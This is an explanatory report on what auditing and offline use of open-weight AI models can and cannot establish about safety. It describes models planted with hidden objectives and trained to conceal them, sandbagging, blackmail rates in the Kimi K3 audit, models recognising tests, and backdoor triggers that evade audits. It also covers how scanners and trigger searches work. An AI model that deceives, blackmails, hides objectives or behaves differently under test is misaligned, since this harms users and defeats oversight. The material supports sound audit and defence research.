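# Open-Weight AI Models: What Independent Audit and Offline Use Do and Do Not Guarantee About Safety

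## What an open-weight release contains and what is claimed for it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, billions of them in a large language model, and they determine how it responds to an input. Someone who has them can run, examine and alter the model on their own hardware without asking the developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and outsiders can only send the model text and read its replies. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current open-weight model, while Anthropic's Claude is closed.

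Supporters of open-weight release argue that it makes AI safer because independent experts can audit the model without relying on the developer's claims, and users can keep it on machines they control. How much of this is true depends on what a release contains and what anyone can learn from it.

### How a model is trained, fine-tuned and run

A language model starts as a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations, the architecture, filled with random numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights. A program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position in a passage the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The error at that position, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. The training program then computes how the loss would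 change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient) and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, the rule is: new weight = old weight − step size × gradient. The program then repeats the process with the next batch of text. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports using windows of 4,097 tokens for Open-1B, a small model from the company Gensyn. The first Swiss Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens in all, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). Nobody writes the resulting weights by hand, and they come without labels.

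This first phase, pretraining, yields a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, updating the same weights in the same way. For Apertus 1.5, the developers first trained on example answers. They then used reinforcement learning to make the models more likely to give answers that a program can verify as correct, and after that trained on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The smaller of the two models went through a last stage based on a published charter of values. Fine-tuning also includes refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests. Its effect is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads them can continue fine-tuning on whatever data they like, producing a derivative model.

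Running a model does not change its weights. Software converts the prompt into tokens, passes them through the architecture, gets a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. But the model's answer depends on more than the weights. A short file called the chat template wraps the user's words in markers that show who is speaking, and whoever operates the model may add standing instructions. In Apertus 1.5, a setting in the chat template switches on a "thinking" mode, which Xu and colleagues report raises the smaller model's mathematical reasoning scores by up to 20 points. The operator may also store each weight with fewer bits (quantization) so that the model fits on a cheaper machine, and may add system-level safeguards such as input filters and monitoring. The developer of a closed model makes all these choices, but with an open-weight model,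 whoever runs it makes them, whether that is the user or a company that rents out access.

### What is in the download, and what is missing

A typical release is a folder of files on a site such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. The weights take up nearly all the space. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights come to about 140 gigabytes. A configuration file gives the dimensions of the architecture, such as the number of layers, so that software can put the weights in the right places. The tokenizer files hold the vocabulary, which in Apertus 1.5 has 266,440 entries, nearly half of them codes for pieces of images. The folder usually also includes a chat template and a page describing the model and its test results.

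A release also comes with a licence, and some licences forbid particular uses. The Apertus developers make people accept a usage policy before they can download anything. Such terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

The folder mostly lacks the model's history: the training data, the training code, and the records of how the developer shaped the model's behaviour (which example answers it used, which answers its raters preferred, and what it taught the model to refuse). In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) measured part of this gap by checking the documentation of 41 releases against 24 disclosure requirements about pretraining. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 requirements on average, and the best met 10. Of these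 27, 23 gave the size of the training data, but only five adequately explained how the developer had acquired it, two broke it down by language, and none provided the training code. The 14 open-source entries averaged 16.07, though some of that difference arises because access to code and data counted towards both a model's classification as open-source and its score.

Newer releases are not reliably better documented. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its first three entries to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Meta named the data sources for Llama 1 and the share it drew from each, but gave no equivalent breakdown for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. Islam and Zaman chose their sample by hand and mostly required a technical report, which probably favours better-documented models. They also left out fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train refusals, so their scores do not measure how well developers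 document the part of training that bears most directly on safety.

### From closed to fully open

A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation. Apertus 1.5, from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, is a current example. Its developers also published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, and the charter they used to guide the model's values. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another fully open model, which was trained on AMD chips and released with checkpoints from every major stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The American Olmo 3 models also came with training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*.

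| What outsiders get | Closed (Claude) | Open-weight (Kimi K3) | Fully open (Apertus 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Yes | Yes, or on their own hardware | Yes, or on their own hardware |
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Rarely, for models of this type | Yes |
| Training data | No | Rarely, for models of this type | Yes |

Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones, so the models an auditor can learn most about are generally not the ones most people want to run.

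The term "open source" confuses matters. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* applies it to models whose source code is public, and counts Kimi as both open-weight and open source. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set a stricter test for AI in 2024. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply what people need in order to modify it:

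- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system;
- information about the data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Weights alone do not meet this definition. When volunteers tested it on existing models, Pythia, OLMo and T5 were among those that passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components or had incompatible legal terms. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* adds that these results are not certifications. It also says that the definition does not enforce responsible development, which means a dangerous model could meet it.

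The definition lets a developer withhold data it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, as long as it describes them. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security specialist Schneier (2024) objected that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative answers that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, and that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the original data. That answer seems right for a programmer who wants to adapt a model, but Schneier has the better argument when it comes to auditing, because an auditor would also have to trust the developer's description of its own data.

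Even if a developer publishes everything, that does not prove that the published recipe produced the published weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and different chips add long sums in different orders. Someone who repeats the training therefore gets slightly different weights and cannot tell whether rounding or a few undisclosed training examples caused the difference. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of the operations in Open-1B's pretraining, so an auditor can recompute any single step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. They call this further tier "fully auditable". Although the model has only 1.6 billion parameters, replaying the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so full verification would need many people to check different steps.

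### The safety claim and the companies behind it

The most prominent recent statement of the case for openness is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, whose signatories urged Washington not to restrict open weights. The debut of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, set off the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that the letter had 25 signatories at first and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. By 3 August it had more than 270.

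The signatories write that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. When models are open-weight, they argue, a broad community can "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". They also say that customers gain control over their own data and avoid depending on a single provider.

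They concede that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. So a developer that discovers a flaw can publish a corrected model but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Many of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips used to run models, whoever trained them. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open-weight models that they host. Many of the others build products on AI models and would like to pay less for them, an argument they make openly in the letter. Closed-model companies have the opposite interest, since a free model that is nearly as good takes customers away from them. OpenAI and Google nevertheless signed later, which left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three still depend on, according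 to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In Anthropic's published reply, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company wanted a ban to protect its business and disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models, so a company's main business is a poor guide to its position and does not show whether the safety claim is true.

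### Five claims in one

The argument that openness makes a model safe to rely on combines five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Outsiders can inspect the model. This is a matter of access: whether people other than the developer can get at the weights and have the skill and hardware to study them.
2. Inspection reveals what matters. An audit would have to find the behaviour that could hurt someone, including behaviour that somebody hid on purpose.
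3. The model in use is the one inspected. The weights, and the settings that affect the answers, would have to match those that the auditor examined.
4. Data stay with the user. Prompts and documents would have to remain on hardware that the user controls.
5. The version stays available. Nobody could withdraw the model or silently replace it.

In practice, a user can easily have offline use without an independent audit, or the reverse. Suppose a clinic downloads a quantized, fine-tuned derivative of a well-studied model and runs it on a computer with no outside connection. Its patients' data stay on that computer and the model version will not change, but quite possibly nobody has audited that particular file. Another user might run the original, audited weights through a hosting company, which then receives every prompt.

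The letter supports some of the five claims better than others. Its signatories argue directly for access and for control of data, and they assume that people who examine a model will find its vulnerabilities. They offer no argument for the third claim, and their remark that modified versions are hard to trace counts against it. The fifth claim and their admission about control both rest on the fact that nobody can take a released model away from its users, whether it is good or dangerous. They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', but that argument concerns the effect of release on society, not whether a user should trust a given model.

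### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

The signatories cite open-source software as a precedent, writing that it "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The comparison is fair for several of the five claims. Anyone can copy Linux, run it without a vendor, and keep an old version if they dislike the project's new direction, and the same is true of downloaded weights.

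The comparison with open-source software works much less well for the claim that inspection reveals what matters. Source code is written in a language designed for people to read, so a reviewer who wants to know whether a program sends passwords to a distant server can look for the lines that open a network connection and read what they do. This is not foolproof, and serious bugs have stayed in public code for years. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers, with no readable instructions. If a model gives bad medical advice whenever a certain phrase appears, that behaviour comes from the combined effect of those numbers, and no line in the file describes it.

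The Open Source Initiative mostly rejects the comparison between open-weight models and open-source software. It points out that people wrote the Linux kernel and that developers can read its source and reliably rebuild the working program from it, whereas language models develop behaviour in ways that are "often unpredictable and inexplicable", and even their creators struggle to repeat the training. Weights are closer to a compiled program, which people run but seldom read. A compiled program has source code, however, and the nearest equivalent for a model would be its training data and code. These do not spell out the model's behaviour either, because data influence a model through patterns, as a contributor to All Things Open observes. Someone who read all 15 trillion tokens behind the first Apertus models still could not confidently predict how those models would answer a new question.

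A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can change that line alone, but a model is usually repaired by more training, which may also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. An auditor of weights therefore has to work largely by experiment, running the model, measuring what happens inside it, changing something and running it again.

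## What an auditor can do with the weights

Customers of a closed model usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send it inputs and read its outputs, sometimes with a limited extra such as fine-tuning on the developer's servers. An auditor who downloads the weights also has white-box access, and can therefore read and alter the weights and the internal computations.

### Testing from the outside

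Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of an auditor testing whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor might write a few hundred questions and send each one twice, once as a user who claims to be conservative and once as one who claims to be liberal. If the answers differ in substance, the auditor has found a problem that anyone can understand. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it can be used on a system of any design and yields concrete evidence of how the system behaves.

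If the answers do not differ, the auditor has learned much less. If a failure occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 5% when p = 3/n. So 3,000 clean tests are still compatible with a failure on one input in a thousand. This calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones users will send. Tests can easily miss a backdoor because it needs a particular trigger.

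Outsiders can run tests like these on closed models too, but at this stage having the weights makes them independent of the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards around a commercial model can hide its capabilities, and that query limits may leave an evaluator with too few results to be statistically meaningful. An auditor who runs a private copy can test the model without those safeguards, run as many queries as the electricity budget allows, and work without an account that someone could suspend.

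That auditor also controls every token that goes into the model, including the chat template's markers. The auditor can therefore write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue (prefilling), remove the markers and have it continue plain text, or have it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Researchers call these black-box techniques because they do not involve looking inside the model, but the developer of a closed model need not offer them.

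An auditor who holds the weights also has a fixed version of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this episode with open-weight releases, which nobody can recall. The withdrawal was good for users, but researchers now need OpenAI's help to repeat those tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists fixed checkpoints and reproducible attack procedures among the benefits of evaluating open weights. A repeated test may not produce the same words, because the software picks tokens partly at random, but any real change in the results must come from the settings or the test, not from a silent update.

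### Reading the activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. These are the activations, and an auditor who has the weights can record them. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the activations alone. In the example about politics, the auditor would:

1. run the model on many conversations with conservative users and many with liberal ones, and save the activation list h from one layer each time;
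2. fit a list of numbers w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) comes out near 1 for conservatives and near 0 for liberals, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1;
3. check the classifier on conversations that it was not fitted to.

If the probe does no better than chance, the model probably isn't carrying information about the user's politics at that layer. Casper, Kolt and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of even-handed answers, though they concede that such methods are imperfect. This one can mislead in two ways. A simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. And a probe that succeeds shows only that the information is present, which is to be expected when users have just stated their politics. Finding out whether the model uses it also requires white-box access, because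 the auditor has to intervene, for instance by subtracting the part of h that lies along w while the model is running and checking whether its answers change.

A probe can only look for something the auditor has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder tries to list what is there without being told. It is a second, much simpler network, and it learns to rebuild each activation list from a small number of ingredients, called features:

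- f = ReLU(Wh + c), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, gives the strength of each feature;
- h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed pattern of activations, rebuilds the original list.

Training minimizes the sum of the rebuilding error and a penalty on the total strength of the features. There are usually many more features than numbers in h, but the penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given token. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and gives it a label, such as "criticism of government". An auditor can scan the labels of the active features for topics that should not be active. However, someone must first train an autoencoder for the model, and the labels are only guesses.

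### Searching with gradients and fine-tuning

Training uses the gradient to change the weights while the text stays the same. An auditor with the weights can instead hold them fixed and use the gradient to change the text. The auditor picks an output the model should never produce and treats it as the correct answer, so the loss falls as that output becomes more likely. Because words can't be adjusted by small amounts as numbers can, a common method uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps that are likely to lower the loss. It then tries them, keeps the best and repeats.

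The inputs this search produces often look like gibberish, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue that human testers or black-box searches would almost never find them. They add that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and then trying the result on the closed one. So open weights also help outside auditors and attackers find flaws in closed models.

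An auditor can also alter the activations directly instead of the text. Activations are continuous values, so the gradient applies without a workaround, and some failures are easier to find this way. However, these failures may not correspond to anything a user could type. It is therefore reassuring if a model withstands the attack, but a failure needs further investigation before anyone reports it as a safety problem.

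Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that the model has but does not show. Refusal training may be hiding them, or the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. The auditor trains a copy on a small set of solved problems and then tests it on different ones. A large improvement after a little training suggests that the ability was already in the weights. Charnock and colleagues say this gives a more reliable upper estimate of what a model can do, and that it is especially valuable for open-weight models because downstream users can fine-tune them too. With enough data, however, fine-tuning teaches the model new abilities, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much training the auditor used.

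### How often auditors find planted behaviour

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high training scores without doing what the scores are supposed to reward, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated without knowing what had been planted, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. *AuditBench* also cites a later game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging.

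Four teams and one model are too few to establish which tools matter, and a team cannot repeat the test once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 target models, all from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations that displayed it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to reveal its behaviour when questioned, with either a milder or a tougher method, which gave four models for each behaviour.

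The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs per target with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain-text continuation, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
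| Generating the user's messages, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make answers more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. On the easiest targets, models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher concealment training, they made the agent slightly worse. On the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and had the tougher training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

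Two of the cases show that white-box tools can help expose one hidden behaviour but not another. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With ordinary chat, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, started asking about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the behaviour had been planted.

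The agent often failed to use evidence that was available to it. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without the helper, the agent never tried it. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles.

Auditors still need the weights, because the three best tools all depend on control over the raw text that enters the model. Having the weights guarantees that control, while a closed developer may or may not provide it. The experiment also needed an open-weight model, even though five of its authors work at Anthropic. But the results undercut the idea that looking inside a model is what makes an audit thorough. If anything, the success rates overstate how well a real audit would do, since the agent knew there was something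 to find and had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues add that explicitly planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that arise gradually in ordinary training. However, more capable agents may get more out of the white-box tools than Haiku 4.5 did.

### An audit of Kimi K3

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Two weeks later, Agarwal (2026) published an independent examination of the model, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*. Agarwal had invited Moonshot to comment four days before publishing and did not wait for an answer.

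Agarwal tested the model in two set-ups. The first was Moonshot's own service, with its content filter active and the model's step-by-step reasoning on. The second ran the official weights on Together AI's servers, with no filter and reasoning off. In a scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, it resorted to blackmail in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on Together's servers, depending on the scoring method. On a test of honesty under pressure, it scored 0.94 in the first set-up and 0.508 in the second.

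The comparison of refusals best illustrates what open weights permit. On Moonshot's service, 70% of harmless test prompts got no proper answer, compared with 4% on Together's. Agarwal traced the gap to Moonshot's filter, which had returned blank replies to most of the harmless prompts. A tester with access only to Moonshot's service could easily have concluded that the model itself was far too cautious.

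The audit cannot establish whether the host, the filter or the reasoning setting lowered the honesty score, because all three changed at once. Anyone with the hardware could help settle this by running the weights with reasoning on and no filter. The audit is also self-published and the work of one person. Agarwal describes all the logs as public, but the detailed logs of K3's answers on two knowledge tests are missing. Agarwal also read 100 of the model's transcripts and found that the model identified the scenario as a test in all of them, and quoted the test's name in 42. Its behaviour in a test it recognises may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

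Agarwal still depended partly on closed developers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored the answers, and OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use" after questions from a test of hazardous biological knowledge passed through its service. The weights were public, but every test was black-box and went through somebody else's servers. Cost may be part of the reason. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, ten times as much as a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits.

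### What a closed developer can offer by contract

Closed developers have a good reply to all this, which is that they can give chosen auditors the same access under contract, and more besides. Casper, Kolt and colleagues describe two ways to do it without letting the weights leak. Auditors can work in a secure room at the company, or they can send their white-box programs to the developer's servers and get back only the results. Charnock and colleagues sort the possible arrangements into three levels:

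- AL1: black-box access and minimal information;
- AL2: partial access to the internals, fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, and substantial information;
- AL3: full white-box access and comprehensive information, which includes the composition of the training data and a controlled way of searching it.

An auditor at the top level would know more about the model than someone who had only downloaded its weights. Until recently, actual audits fell far short of that level. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. They say evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

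Access improved in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

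This kind of access covers things that no download contains. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in the argument because it wants to do this work itself, but the argument seems right, and it applies equally to open-weight models. An auditor who downloads a finished model cannot tell from it what earlier versions did inside the company, or whether anyone there was watching.

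White-box access typically does not include training data either, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, and few open-weight developers publish theirs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful material and images of child abuse in widely used training sets, which required access to the data. A developer can give a few people that access under contract, or give it to everyone through a fully open release.

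So the best contracts now allow a deeper audit than open weights do, but a less independent one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article also mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argue that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company under examination.

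Auditors don't need a contract to test an open-weight model, and nobody can veto their findings. Other people can also check the findings. Anyone who doubts Agarwal's blackmail figures can rerun the scenario on the same weights, whereas readers mostly have to trust what METR writes about Anthropic's unreleased models.

The two arrangements also differ in who can take part and who provides the resources. A contract covers only the few groups that the developer invites, and the developer has to spend staff time on security and supervision. With open weights, a university unknown to AI companies can start without an invitation, but it has to find the money, computers and expertise itself.

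### Who does the auditing

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists independent scrutiny and a broader pool of evaluators among the benefits of open weights. It was written partly by employees of Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Outsiders can audit such a model, as the paper claims, but releasing the weights does not oblige or pay anyone to do so.

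Governments have done some of the work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared before the planned release of K3's weights, so it did not depend on the public download. UK AISI also compares leading open-weight models with closed ones on hacking tasks. These evaluations mainly test how capable a model is, and were not designed to find out whether it misleads its users or has something planted in it.

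Private evaluators are few, and most are nonprofits. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on their main difficulty: "the problem, as always, is money". A closed developer under public pressure has a reason to pay for an audit of its own model, but it is less clear who has a reason to pay for a thorough audit of a model that anyone can use for free. A hospital or bank that depends on the model might, but it would bear the whole cost while every other user shared the benefit.

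There seems to be no public count of open-weight releases that have had an independent safety audit. The easiest examples to find involve famous models. Besides K3, Agarwal cites an independent evaluation of its predecessor Kimi K2.5 by Yong, Mahajan and colleagues (2026). Derivative models are a much bigger problem. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and those are only one kind of derivative.

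An automated auditing agent like the one in AuditBench costs far less than a team of specialists and can examine many models in parallel. But even with the best tool, the agent missed the planted behaviour in 42% of its runs, although it had been told to be suspicious of the models.

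## Why inspecting the weights cannot rule out hidden behaviour

When an auditor finds no hidden behaviour in a model, the evidence is the same whether there is none or the auditor missed it. Most people who want an audit want confirmation that there is none, which is the hardest result to support.

### No separate part to find

Weights contain no readable instructions, so an auditor cannot find a backdoor in them the way a reviewer finds a suspicious line in a program. The auditor also cannot count on finding a separate component for the backdoor, because it is typically a change spread over many weights that also help produce ordinary answers.

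*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models of 1 to 24 billion weights that had been given a backdoor during pretraining, so that a trigger made them switch languages. The researchers identified the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) most involved in processing the trigger, and those most involved in setting the output language in normal use. Of the heads on at least one list, 18% to 43% were on both. So an auditor can't find such a backdoor just by looking for components that serve no ordinary purpose.

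Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, say that completely reverse-engineering a large model is intractable. Researchers therefore look for traces that a backdoor leaves, and a trace can be a reliable sign of a backdoor without showing how it works. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified triggers in small models from the weights alone. Khilar then restored the original values of all the weights that the method had read, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

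### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Most audits therefore rest on running the model, and n clean tests still allow a failure rate p of about 3/n. That figure is a 95% upper bound, the value of p at which the chance of n clean results drops to 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3;
- for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

With 10,000 clean prompts, the bound is 3/10,000, or about 300 failures per million similar requests. To lower it to one per million, the auditor would need three million clean prompts.

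The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure and that the prompts are independent. Ten thousand variations on 50 templates provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent prompts. The biggest limitation is that the bound covers only requests drawn from the same mix as the test prompts. If that mix never contains a backdoor's trigger, the test provides no information about the backdoor.

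One of Khilar's examples is a small model trained to name capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model should still answer Lima, but the backdoored version agrees with the user when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". No sensible set of geography questions contains that phrase, so the backdoored model does as well as a clean one however many questions the auditor asks. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, make the same point about text classifiers, noting that a compromised model can look fully functional if the trigger is missing from the test set. The auditor is also unlikely to find the phrase by guessing, because it is four tokens long and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases.

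The auditor may not need the exact phrase, though. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. But a trigger can also be an ordinary detail. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes sleeper agents, models with a backdoor that can be set off by a detail such as the year mentioned in the operator's instructions. If every prompt in an audit carries the current date, the audit can't show what the model will do next year.

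### Searching for the trigger

Ordinary prompts may never set off a backdoor, so researchers have built tools that search for the trigger. But Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, for some classes of model and under a cryptographic assumption, a backdoor can be undetectable even to an auditor with full access to the weights. The proof does not cover today's language models. Khilar points out that results of this type assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. An attacker who has to train the model on poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the bad behaviour, has less freedom. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that if a model can learn a trigger this way, an auditor can reconstruct it.

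Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, start from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner gives the model only the chat template's marker for the start of a user's message and lets it write, under 510 different settings for how the software picks tokens. The resulting text often includes poisoned examples, trigger and all. The scanner collects the fragments that recur, puts each in front of ordinary prompts, and checks for three signs:

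- the fragment's tokens attend mainly to one another, while the rest of the prompt attends to them very little;
- the model's answers become less varied;
- the answers differ sharply from those the model gives without the fragment.

The auditor needs only the model files and a machine to run them on, and doesn't have to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance. According to TechForge's *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models whose backdoor made them write insecure code. But 13 clean models is a small sample, so by the same calculation as before (without the shortcut for small p), the scanner could still raise false alarms on up to about 21% of clean models.

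Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed reply, and that it may miss other types of backdoor altogether. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise, that a backdoored model readily reproduces memorised examples, on a different backdoor. Its trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used a single sampling setting and did not evaluate the whole scanner, but it suggests that models don't always reproduce memorised examples so readily.

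Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, consider a defender who knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. The defender has the weights but no training data or clean copy of the model for comparison. The researchers built roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, to test methods for this situation. Their most successful method simply inserts each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into some 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the bad behaviour follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

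These results overstate how well the method would work in a real audit, because the researchers had put the real trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger worked. A real auditor would have neither advantage. Testing 24,000 single tokens takes 3.6 million answers, and testing every pair of them would take about 86 billion. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the trigger. They instead found generic jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards but are unrelated to the backdoor.

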